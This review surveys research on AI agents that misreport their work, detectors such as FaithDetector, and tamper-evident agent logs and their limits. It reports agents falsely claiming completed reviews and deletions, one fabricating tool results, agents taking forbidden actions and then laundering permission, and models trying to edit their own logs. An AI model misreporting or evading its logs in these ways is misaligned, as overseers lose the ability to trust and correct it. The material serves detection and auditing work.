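The evidence for misattribution is weaker than it appears from the 81% figure, because large result files contain so many numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly changed numbers from the papers to create wrong values, and 88% of these also appeared somewhere in the agent's files. An invented number would therefore often look like a misattributed one. The baseline score is a convincing case because the measure and the value both match. It is less clear what happened when an agent reported a multiplier of 1.57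 and the only matching entry was a time of 1.57 seconds.

### Checking reports automatically

Several of these groups also tried to automate the comparison of reports with records. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim that simpler rules couldn't settle, then judged 99 of these claims by hand. The model's labels matched theirs on only 56% of the claims. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model labelled 67% of the claims as supported, while they labelled 36% as supported.

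Their procedure had marked 35.3% of all claims as unsupported, but after this result they drew no conclusion from the figure. The human judgements don't provide a rate either, because the 99 claims were chosen to cover each of the model's verdicts rather than at random. The study therefore doesn't show how often agents make false claims. The findings on omission are less affected, since a lenient model would tend to undercount omissions by crediting the report with actions it didn't mention.

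Yang and colleagues had more success with FaithDetector. It gives GPT-6 Astra the complete report, the records from before the report, and instructions based on the four categories of error. The model identifies the claims that can be checked and returns a verdict with evidence for each. On 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, FaithDetector achieved a macro-F1 of 93.06%. This is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The same model scored 80.42% when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector's published percentages correspond to these counts:

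| Human verdict | Flagged by FaithDetector | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful (484 claims) | 421 | 63 |
| Faithful (1,872 claims) | 42 | 1,830 |

A developer who checked only the claims FaithDetector flagged would miss about one in eight of the unfaithful ones. Some of its false alarms occur because it is too strict. In one case, an agent reported that installing a project's software packages had created a file. It normally does, and the human annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards.

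The score also leaves out the hardest cases, because Yang and colleagues excluded claims they couldn't settle themselves. They acknowledge that their verdicts may contain some of the same errors as the detector's. All the reports come from SWE-chat, so the detector may do worse on private company projects. And if developers used the detector to train agents, the agents might learn to write false claims that it doesn't catch.

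Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a conventional program to check numbers. Just searching the files for a reported value let through between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, so the program also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the result file. It then checks that slightly different values wouldn't fit equally well.

The program certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those were correct. But 80 of the 126 numbers it didn't certify were also correct, so a missing certificate is only a reason to check the number more closely. A language model given the same evidence as the human annotators accepted 95% of the properly sourced numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The two methods work better together. Both accepted the same 52 of the numbers that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, and 51 of those were correct.

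### Why the rates differ

The 80% from OverclaimBench and the 37% from Yang and colleagues measure different things. OverclaimBench's figure covers only incomplete reviews. Of all 1,140 runs, 55% ended with a misleading report and 36% with an explicit false claim. The 36% is close to Yang and colleagues' figure, but it covers only claims to have reviewed everything, while theirs covers any claim about the work.

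The rate of unfaithfulness also depends on whether reports or individual claims are counted. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of reports, but about 21% of the individual claims in the FaithDetector test were unfaithful. A long report is more likely than a short one to contain an unfaithful claim, even if each claim is equally reliable. Unsettled claims can lower the report-level rate, because a report whose only doubtful claim is unsettled doesn't count as unfaithful.

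Smyth and colleagues designed large reviews that would tempt an agent to cut corners, while SWE-chat contains sessions from whatever work developers happened to be doing. The developers chose to record their sessions, and sessions whose results they abandoned may be missing.

A model can do well on one kind of task and badly on another. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps and put them under pressure, for example with a limit on searches or a notice threatening the agent's future use. The researchers compared each agent's statements with what it had observed and done by that point. They counted false statements, concealment of known problems and evasive wording, but not honest reports of failure.

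In the app tasks, Claude Opus 5 had no deceptive runs among those on which the judge reached a verdict. In OverclaimBench, it falsely claimed a full review in more than half of its incomplete runs. One possible reason for the difference is that problems in the app tasks often produced an error message, which the agent could pass on to the user, while an agent that skips a file gets no such message. The two studies also used different judges, so this explanation is a guess.

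Other models made plainly false claims in the app tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota while cleaning out a mailbox and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible conversations. GLM 5.3 FlashX wrote fake tool results into its message, including reference numbers for returned goods, when the real calls had produced only errors. A reader would need the harness's log to detect this, because the message appeared to contain the evidence.

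The result can depend on the judge, even when the papers and criteria are the same. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model check 30 papers from *Into the Unknown*, it passed 12 on research integrity, while the original judge had passed six. The two judges agreed on which developers' agents performed best as a group, but 30 papers are too few to establish a ranking.

### Showing the agent its own log

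An agent might write a false report because it has lost track of a long run. If so, showing the agent its log before it writes should help. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) tested this for reports about actions the agent had no permission to take.

In one experiment, four open-weight models worked on simulated workplace tasks, such as cutting a company's computing costs. Each task had two versions that differed in one fact, which determined whether the agent was allowed to take a particular action. After reading that the action wasn't allowed, the agents still took it in 2% to 13% of runs, depending on the model.

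Some agents acted first and then asked for permission as if they hadn't. In one run, a model called Muse Glimmer stopped a group of computers that another team had reserved for a customer demonstration, then requested permission to stop them. The request failed, and the agent told the user that it had not stopped the computers. Fayyazi and colleagues call this retroactive permission laundering. A log that lists the calls in order shows that the action came first, but the person who receives the request can't tell this from its wording.

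Reports were false in 70% of the violations where the agent asked for permission afterwards and in 8% of the others. This gap is partly because Muse Glimmer asked afterwards much more often than the other models, and its reports were false about 70% of the time whether it asked or not. When the researchers compared violations by the same model on the same type of task, false reports were 2.8 times as likely when the agent asked afterwards.

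Fayyazi and colleagues then added a single message before the agent wrote its report, which was either a neutral request, a general reminder, the true activity log or an "evidence contract" that sets requirements for what the report must contain. The log reduced false reports after late requests only from 80% to 71%. Most false reports persisted even when the model had an accurate record, so lost information can't be the main explanation in these runs. A log might help more after a long file review, where an agent could have forgotten what it had read, but this experiment didn't test that.

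The evidence contract had mixed effects. In one test with Muse Glimmer, it raised the share of candid reports from 19% to 45%, but false reports after a violation fell only from 31% to 29%. With gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, it increased false reports from 16% to 42%, because the model more often wrote that it had followed the rules.

The exact figures are uncertain because a language model judged the reports. In one small audit, a second model rejected the judge's "candid" label for 10 of 19 reports and classed nine of those 10 as false. False reports may therefore have been more common than the main figures indicate.

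Stopping the unauthorised action worked better than changing the instructions for the report. Fayyazi and colleagues used signals inside the model to detect a likely violation before each tool call. At the first warning, they altered the model's internal signals and had it rewrite that step. At later warnings, the system asked a simulated approver before the call could run. Across three of the models, the share of runs in which the agent committed a violation and then misreported it fell from 9.6% to 1.1%.

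## Whether the log itself can be trusted, and who can read it

In most products the harness writes the log, but the log is usually an ordinary file or database that anyone with access can change later.

An agent may be able to edit its own log. A coding agent often runs commands on the same computer where the harness keeps the log, and unless permissions prevent it, a command that can edit project files can edit the log too. AI developers have reported that models under test occasionally tried to alter records of their own work. An intruder may also want to remove the traces of a break-in, and a company may be tempted to rewrite the log after its agent has caused damage.

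*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a production database, the live copy that a business depends on. Investigators then need to know which command ran, whether an automatic rule checked it and whether a person approved it. Developers' usual tools for tracing agents can't settle a dispute about these facts, because they are designed for an honest operator and keep logs that the operator can edit.

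### Linking each entry to the one before

The usual way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain, built from the same kind of hash that Assay uses to spot stale test results. SHA-256, a common method of computing a hash, produces 64 characters for data of any length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, states the rule for a proposed log format:

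previous hash in entry N = SHA-256(entry N − 1)

Entry N − 1 already contains the hash of entry N − 2, so each hash depends on the whole log up to that point. The kettle log could look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shop A's kettle page: €32 | none | 7d3f |
| 2 | Shop A's delivery page: €6 | 7d3f | a91c |
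| 3 | Shop B's kettle page: €35, free delivery | a91c | 40be |

If someone changes the €6 to €9, the hash of entry 2 becomes, say, 52d8, but entry 3 still contains a91c, and anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. Removing entry 2, or swapping it with entry 1, also leaves entry 3 with a hash that doesn't match the entry before it. The software has to write every entry in one standard form before hashing it, because the same data with its fields in a different order would give a different hash.

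A hash chain alone doesn't protect the last entry, since no later entry contains its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, and the chain exposed the change at every position except the final event. Someone could also cut off the last 500 entries, and the other 9,500 would still form a valid chain. Someone who can rewrite the whole file can change entry 2 and recompute every later hash.

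The remedy is to keep a copy of the latest hash where that person can't change it. If the user has written down 40be, any altered, shortened or recomputed log will end in a different hash. Sharif's format computes one hash for the whole session when it closes, and Sharif recommends storing that hash in a separate system that only accepts additions. Until it is stored there, nothing outside the log would reveal a change.

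### Who holds the signing key

A digital signature makes it harder to recompute the chain. The software that writes the log signs entries, or groups of entries, with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures but can't produce new ones. Someone who wanted to alter entry 2 without being detected would need the private key as well as access to the file.

The value of a signature depends on who holds the private key. In Sharif's format, signatures are optional and made with the agent's own key, and readers assume that the agent wrote a record unless the record names another component. In *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so the agent can't forge them.

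This works only if the agent can't read the key. Maxwell (2026) warns in *Epistemic Guard* that a recorder running inside the agent's process shares its memory with the agent. A key stored in a file is also exposed if the agent and the recorder use the same account on the computer. Arslan found this problem while testing Janus, his system for agents that handle money. Every participant had its own key, but the agent could also read the key of the program that checked its loans, so he changed the setup to give each participant only its own keys.

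The reader also needs the correct public key. An outside review of Janus found that one of its audit tools would accept a log that a forger had re-signed with a different key. The tool now checks the log against a key the auditor supplies, and warns the auditor if there is none.

Signatures don't protect against the legitimate holder of the key. An operator who has it can write a second history, sign every entry and show whichever version is more convenient.

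### Proving one entry among 1,024

To check an early entry against the latest hash in a chain, an auditor needs all the entries in between. A company may be unwilling to hand over 1,024 entries to settle a dispute about one of them. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets the auditor check that entry without the entries in between.

The software hashes each of the 1,024 entries, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512 hashes. It repeats the pairing until, after ten rounds in total, a single hash called the root remains. Changing any entry changes the root.

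To prove that entry 5 belongs to the log, the company supplies the entry and ten hashes. The auditor hashes entry 5 and combines the result with the hash of entry 6, its partner in the first round. The auditor then combines that result with the hash covering entries 7 and 8, then the one covering entries 1 to 4, then 9 to 16, and so on up to 513 to 1,024. If the final result matches a root the auditor already trusts, entry 5 was in the log when the software computed that root.

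For a log of N entries, the proof contains about log₂ N hashes. That is 10 hashes for 1,024 entries, 11 for 2,048, and 20 for about a million. With SHA-256, ten hashes take up 320 bytes. The proof doesn't include the text of any other entry.

The auditor still has to get the root from somewhere other than the company's current copy of the log. Agent Flight Recorder, the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, does this by publishing its roots. It builds a tree for each group of events, which it calls an epoch, and links the groups in a chain:

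R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t − 1))

Here H is the hash function, M(t) is the Merkle root of group t, R(t − 1) is the value published for the previous group, and ‖ joins values end to end. The system writes R(t) to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep and whose past entries are very hard to change.

If the operator keeps two versions of the log, each can be valid by itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues created second versions that split from the log at ten different points. Checking the chain and the tree detected none of them, but comparing the second versions with the published values detected all ten.

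Work logged since the last published root is unprotected, so publishing less often leaves a longer gap. With one event per second and a root for every 100 events, the gap is up to 100 seconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that this would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and about $6,900 on Ethereum itself. A root for every ten events would reduce the gap to ten seconds and cost about $23 on the low-cost network. These estimates use measured computation for each publication but assumed network prices.

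A blockchain is mainly useful when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. For a company's internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough. Two companies that already trust the same timestamping service can use that service instead of a blockchain.

### False and missing entries

The table shows what each combination of methods would detect. It assumes that the person making the change doesn't have the private key, except in the fourth row, and that the operator published the latest hash before the change.

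| Change or fault | Hash chain | Chain and signatures | Chain, signatures and published hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering, removing or reordering earlier entries | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Doing so and recomputing the later hashes | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Cutting off the end | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Writing a second history with the private key | Missed | Missed | Detected |
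| Never logging an event | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Writing a false entry in the first place | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Real systems can do slightly better than the middle column indicates. Janus, for example, can sign a list of everything in a copy of the log, which makes it possible to detect that the end is missing. Its verifier initially failed to detect a missing end because its tests had removed parts only from the middle of the log.

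Cryptography does not solve the problems in the last two rows. If a tool reports success for an action that failed, the recorder signs and stores the false report. Maxwell calls the result a "validly signed false receipt". Someone who takes over the recorder's computer can also write false entries from then on, with correct hashes and signatures. Agent Flight Recorder protects only the history from before the break-in, a limit that Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described for secure logs in 1999.

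Entries can also be lost by accident. In one of Arslan's tests, he stopped the main copy of Janus while it was recording and switched to a backup. The backup was missing one of 40 entries that Janus had already confirmed as stored, but the log still passed verification.

### Four designs

Four recent systems combine these methods with different ways of capturing what an agent does. The earliest is from Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*.

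| Design | Published | What captures the action | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability-First Agents | December 2025 | A wrapper around the tools, with a separate signing service | Under 6.5% extra running time |
| Agent Flight Recorder | September 2026 | Software that intercepts tool calls | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event |
| Janus | September 2026 | A separate process that approves and records each step | 5.4 milliseconds per step under light load |
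| Epistemic Guard | November 2026 | A proxy, or go-between, that relays messages between the agent and its tools | 17.9 milliseconds to check a typical reply |

The four overhead figures are for different things, so they can't be used to rank the designs, but all are small compared with the seconds a language model often takes to respond.

Gupta's design starts from a written specification of what the agent may do. For each tool call, the wrapper creates a signed receipt with the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the arguments and the result. Small "audit agents", some of them language models and some fixed rules, compare the receipts with the specification. If something looks wrong, the system prompts the agent for an explanation, then signs and stores it. The signature shows that the agent gave this explanation, but it is still the agent's own account of its reasoning and may be false.

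In 150 test episodes, Gupta's system took 11.9 seconds on average to detect a violation, compared with 21.8 seconds for simpler log monitoring. These results are weak evidence of how well the system works, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The text gives the improvement as 12.4%, but the two averages imply 45%. The text also gives a correction time of about six seconds and a false alarm rate below 7%, but the results table lists 9.2 seconds and 9%.

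Agent Flight Recorder records more about each action. The record can include the action the model proposed, the rules it was checked against, any human approval, the command that ran, its effect, the sources the agent had read, the software versions, and any agent that delegated the task. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning, partly because it may contain private information and partly because some model providers may forbid customers from logging it.

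Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, against 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took much longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the system builds the tree and signs the root at the end of each group. With trees and published roots, the system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and second history in the tests. This is expected from the mathematics, so the tests mainly show that the code works as designed. Most of the events were artificial, but 38 came from real coding runs and were used to check the speed.

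Unlike the other three, Janus stores its decision before the action goes ahead. An auditor can later use the log and a single public key to recompute every decision from the information Janus had at the time. Arslan forced the system to crash 225 times at different points, and each time it recovered to the same outcome as an uninterrupted run. On a laptop, the verifier checked a log of 100 million events in just over four minutes. The median delay rose from 5.4 to 66 milliseconds when 256 steps ran at once, well above Arslan's target of 25.

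Arslan also had a language model assess 50 loan applications without telling it that the limit was €5,000. The model approved six loans above the limit. An ordinary agent given the same model outputs paid all six, while the version with Janus paid none. Arslan notes that a three-line rule in the ordinary agent would also have stopped the payments. Janus adds a signed record of the model's reasons, the facts of each application and the grounds for refusal.

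While preparing this experiment, Arslan found a serious flaw in Janus. After a person approved a payment of 100, the agent could substitute a payment of 1,000,000, and Janus would treat it as approved. The log recorded both amounts correctly, but the audit still passed because it rechecked each decision separately and never compared the amount the person had seen with the amount in the later decision. Janus now ties each approval to the exact proposal. Reviewers found five ways around the first version of this fix, and Arslan then closed them.

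Epistemic Guard checks the agent's final message against the log. Its proxy handles tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Only the proxy holds the signing key, and it records whether each call succeeded, failed, never ran or crashed. A small language model then finds claims of completed actions in the agent's reply, and the software searches for a signed receipt of a matching successful call.

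In Maxwell's tests, the software rejected all 200 receipts he had altered and correctly classified all 40 calls, including those he had made fail. It was less accurate at checking replies, scoring 93.2% on a prepared set of 250 replies and 76.7% on 60 runs with live tools. In the live runs, it caught 25 of 26 false claims but also flagged 13 of 34 acceptable replies. In seven of those 13, the agent had honestly reported that something it tried hadn't worked.

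### Can an agent act without leaving a record?

Gupta claims that, in the Verifiability-First design, "an agent cannot perform an undetected operation", because every valid tool call has to pass through the wrapper, which creates a receipt, and the system rejects any call without one. This argument doesn't cover calls that never reach the system, since it can't reject those.

The agents in Gupta's tests could run code. If the script in the 15-file example also sent an email, the wrapper would create a receipt for running the script but not for sending the email. Gupta's own results also fit poorly with the claim, since the receipts allowed a perfect reconstruction of the agent's actions in only 85% of the episodes.

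Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of Agent Flight Recorder, and that nobody can tell from the log alone whether an event is missing within a group. Maxwell states that Epistemic Guard covers everything only if the agent has no other way to act, such as a command line or a built-in web tool. A company could accept that restriction for an agent that only makes payments, but a coding agent without a command line wouldn't be much use.

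Janus has two modes, and only one can block an action. When it acts as a proxy for MCP tools, the request reaches the tool only after Janus has stored its approval. In the other mode, the agent's own program carries out the action and is supposed to stop if Janus refuses. If the program makes a payment that Janus refused, the log shows the refusal, but only the payment system's records show the payment. Arslan used the second mode in all his tests with a real language model.

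A company can make the recorder harder to bypass by giving it something the agent needs. If only the recorder has the password for the payment system, the agent can't pay without it. Arslan describes another system, Proof of Execution, that relies on this arrangement. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running, so that an operator can't secretly switch off part of the recording. They haven't built this, and they expect some ways around it to remain.

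Outside records can also expose an omission, for example when a bank statement lists two payments and a log with valid hashes lists only one.

### Proposals for a common format

If every company used the same log format, auditors could check agents from different developers with the same software. Several people proposed such formats in 2026 as Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and publication doesn't mean the IETF supports it. Each version is valid for at most six months.

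| Draft | What it covers | Version | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit Trail | Hash-chained logs of agent sessions | 01 (August 2026) | 19 February 2027 |
| Verifiable Agent Conversation Records | Signed records of messages, tool calls and reasoning | 00 (February 2026) | 29 August 2026 |
| AGTP-LOG | Entries that the log's operator signs | 02 (May 2026) | 27 November 2026 |

Version numbers start at 00. The second draft, IETF's *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, also has a later version. A fourth draft, AER-1, defines a receipt for a single tool call and had reached version 26 when Maxwell cited it. Epistemic Guard can read and write the AER-1 format. Another draft in the IETF archive proposes an architecture for linking a user's intent, the delegation of tasks, permissions and actions across separate records.

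All of these are individual proposals. Their file names contain an author's name, where drafts adopted by an IETF working group normally have "ietf". The IETF's status page for the first version of Sharif's draft describes it as an individual draft. The draft lists "Standards Track" as its intended status, but that is the author's aim and not a decision by the IETF.

The proposals also disagree on basic points, such as how much of the model's reasoning to record. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) includes the reasoning where it is available, while Sharif's proposal stores at most a hash of it. Signing can show that a record hasn't changed since someone signed it, but it can't provide the "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior" promised in the slides presenting the Birkholz draft at an IETF meeting. Whether the record matched the agent's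 behaviour depends on what the recorder observed.

Sharif's second version, from August 2026, addresses one weakness of ordinary logs: a log that the software writes after an action can't show that any rule was checked beforehand. The new version labels each record as written before, during or after the action. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, a record has to come before any action that changes something outside the agent. The label is only as reliable as the software that writes it. Sharif also recommends timestamps from an outside service for more sensitive uses.

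### Who can read the log

A tamper-evident log is of little use to a user who can't see it. When an agent runs on an operator's servers, the operator holds the full log and chooses what the interface displays, even if it publishes a hash of the log. To check an entry from Agent Flight Recorder, a user needs the operator to supply the entry, its Merkle proof and often a decryption key. If the operator loses these, the hash on the blockchain shows only that a log once existed.

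Companies also have good reasons to restrict access. The log of a purchase may contain the buyer's address, and the log of an agent that sorts email contains messages from people who never agreed to its use. Birkholz and colleagues warn that prompts, tool results and reasoning may all contain personal or confidential information. They also want companies to record who reads the logs.

Sharif's solution is to log hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the raw data. In the kettle example, the entry for shop A's delivery page would contain a hash in place of "€6". A user could confirm that a saved copy of the page was the one the agent received, but couldn't read the charge in the log. Companies that want to keep the original data have to store it in a separate system. Hashing is also weak protection for short, predictable values, because anyone can hash every plausible delivery charge and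 see which one matches.

Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the contents of each event with its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read nothing else. But the system derives these keys from a single key for the whole group of events, so anyone who obtained that key through a court order could read every event in the group.

Removing an entry from a hash chain to delete personal data breaks the link to the next entry. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets people require a company to erase their data in some cases. Sharif's format replaces the entry with a placeholder that contains the original hash, the type of action, and when and why the entry was deleted. Readers can still check the chain and see that something was removed. If the contents are encrypted, the operator can destroy the key instead. In Agent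 Flight Recorder, the operator must also destroy the group's key, because anyone who has it can derive the event's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying the keys always satisfies the GDPR.

Rules differ on how long companies must keep logs. According to Birkholz and colleagues, the payment card industry's security standard requires 12 months, with the last three immediately available. US rules for federal cloud services require 12 months of active storage and 18 more in an archive. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months. Birkholz and colleagues recommend at least 12 months for agent records, but longer storage puts more personal data at risk if someone breaks in.

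### Logging duties in the EU

The AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess whether a person is creditworthy. They don't cover an ordinary shopping assistant, so they give the buyer of the kettle no right to a log.

Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify situations in which the system may pose a risk. For certain biometric identification systems, they must also include when each use began and ended, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

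Article 19 requires providers, broadly the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own names, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, and requires them to monitor how the systems operate. Financial firms may have to keep logs longer under other rules. Birkholz and colleagues also list a duty to give logs to the authorities when they make a reasoned request.

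These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July 2026. Arslan gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems that assess creditworthiness, and *The National Law Review* (2026) reports 2 August 2028 for some other high-risk systems. The August version of Sharif's draft still gives the old date.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logging but doesn't prescribe hash chains, signatures or any other cryptographic protection. EU rules for the financial sector require firms to protect their logs against tampering, deletion and unauthorised access. A lender that uses a high-risk AI system may therefore need to protect its logs better than the AI Act alone requires.

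## How people check AI work with these records

Reading a log or opening a source takes time, and people delegate work to agents largely to save time. A check is worth making when its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss from the error > effort of the check

Suppose an agent draws up a shop's delivery schedule, and an unnoticed mistake leads to 200 minutes of phone calls for the owner. The agent makes such a mistake in 5% of schedules, and the owner catches half of them when she checks. Checking then saves her an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 200 = 5 minutes of calls per schedule, so it is worth doing only if it takes less than 5 minutes.

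A better display of the agent's work can change this result. If it cuts the check from 8 minutes to 4, the check saves more time than it takes, even though the owner catches no more mistakes than before. If it instead raises the chance of catching a mistake from 0.5 to 0.9, the saving rises to 9 minutes, which is more than the 8 minutes the check takes. The formula doesn't count the time lost to false alarms, when the owner "corrects" a schedule that was right.

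The owner usually has to guess the chance of an error. If a tidy display makes her think the agent gets only 1% of schedules wrong, a check will seem to save just one minute on average, and she will skip a 3-minute check that was worth making. A display can do harm by making people more confident, even if it also makes checking quicker.

### What people miss in an ordinary trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent that uses a web browser. The agent worked through Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface whose trace combines a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Much of the text is therefore the agent's own account rather than a harness log. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who knew something about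 agents.

In the formative study, which was meant to find problems with the existing trace, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again, so the results reflect the work of both the person and the agent.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List a recipe site's tuna appetisers in a file | 10 | 5 |
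| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the trace, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two.

The aquarium task compared annual passes with daily tickets for four visits by two adults and two young children. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI flagged it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

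Several participants checked the trace only when something in the final answer seemed wrong. This is often sensible. If an odd-looking schedule raises the shop owner's estimate of the chance of a mistake from 5% to 30%, a check that catches half of the mistakes saves 30 minutes on average instead of 5. But a total based on an estimated ticket price looks ordinary, so nothing prompts the user to check the trace.

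Other participants noticed a problem but didn't correct it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway. Another saw that the agent had found only five of the six relevant tuna recipes and thought five was probably enough. That is reasonable when a missing recipe hardly matters, but it means researchers can't always assume that participants missed the errors they didn't correct.

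### Three shorter displays

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. The Flowchart has a box for each important action and arrows showing their order. The Citation display is a short written justification with underlined phrases that link to screenshots. The Specification display has a checklist of what must be true for the answer to be right, such as a train search being set to Friday, and a list of assumptions, such as a museum member not wanting to bring guests.

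The researchers made the displays by hand from real runs. Participants imagined that they had given the agent a task and come back to a finished answer. They then judged whether the answer was correct, with "insufficient information" as a third option. The full trace was always available beside the shorter display.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
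|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The figures for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so each display is only three judgements ahead of the one above it. Each display had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. The Flowchart's errors may have been the hardest to find, so the ranking is weak evidence about the displays.

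Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done it in a similar way. But a sensible process is a poor test of the answer, because an agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still read the wrong row of a price list. A flowchart makes the sequence of steps easy to judge but gives little detail about how the agent carried out each one.

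Visible evidence could give people false confidence. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of. Others believed they had checked everything when they had missed a screenshot.

Participants liked the list of assumptions and used it to find errors. One valued the Specification display because it marked what the agent could not find, which the other two displays left out. But some felt lost without the order of events, and participants went back to the full trace eight times with the Specification display, compared with four for the Flowchart and two for the Citation display. Eight participants ranked the displays by how helpful they expected each to be for checking an answer. On average, they ranked the long original trace first, although it was the least liked across all 12 participants.

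### A faster check with the same errors missed

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, and a yellow question mark if evidence was missing. Clicking one took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

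| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time for all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when participants correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one didn't help them reject more errors. The gain came from two right answers that participants had rejected with the ordinary trace.

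Participants found errors 41 seconds faster, a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions. Because there were so few participants, the 95% confidence interval for this effect runs from a large saving to a slight delay. The interval for the rise in confidence when participants accepted a wrong answer only just excludes zero.

Participants' confidence was also a worse guide to accuracy with the new interface. With the ordinary trace, their confidence averaged 5.0 when they accepted a right answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8. A user who rechecked only the answers they felt unsure about would have caught some of the errors with the ordinary trace, but with the new interface their doubts would have been little help in finding the wrong answers.

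The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers again prepared the display by hand and followed the agent's text, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to settle, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Many redid the task in the browser and so depended less on either display, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

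### Rebuilding the pages behind an answer

Much of a log is irrelevant to checking the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs of web agents on two public sets of tasks. Two researchers labelled each step as evidence if a person would need it to trace or verify how the agent reached its answer. Of the 1,177 steps, 297 (25%) qualified. The rest were mostly scrolling, loading home pages, failed attempts and abandoned searches. The labelling took about 20 hours, or 12 to 13 minutes per run, which is longer than many users would want to spend checking an answer.

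An ordinary link often omits what the agent did on the page. In one run, a user wanted the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The agent searched an apartment site, applied a student filter and sorted the results by price. An ordinary link may open the site without these settings, so the user would have to enter them again.

HANSEL, the system the three researchers built, reconstructs the page from the agent's log. It first converts the log into a standard list of the agent's observation, reasoning, action and web address at each step. It then groups consecutive steps at the same address into a page, and a language model selects the pages and passages behind the final answer. Finally, HANSEL opens each selected page in a built-in browser, repeats the agent's logged clicks, scrolling, typing and filters, and highlights the relevant passages in red.

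In the apartment example, the highlighted location is Highland Park, a different city from Detroit. The user can correct the location on the rebuilt page and keep the filter and sorting. The page is live, though, so if the site has changed since the run, the user won't see exactly what the agent saw.

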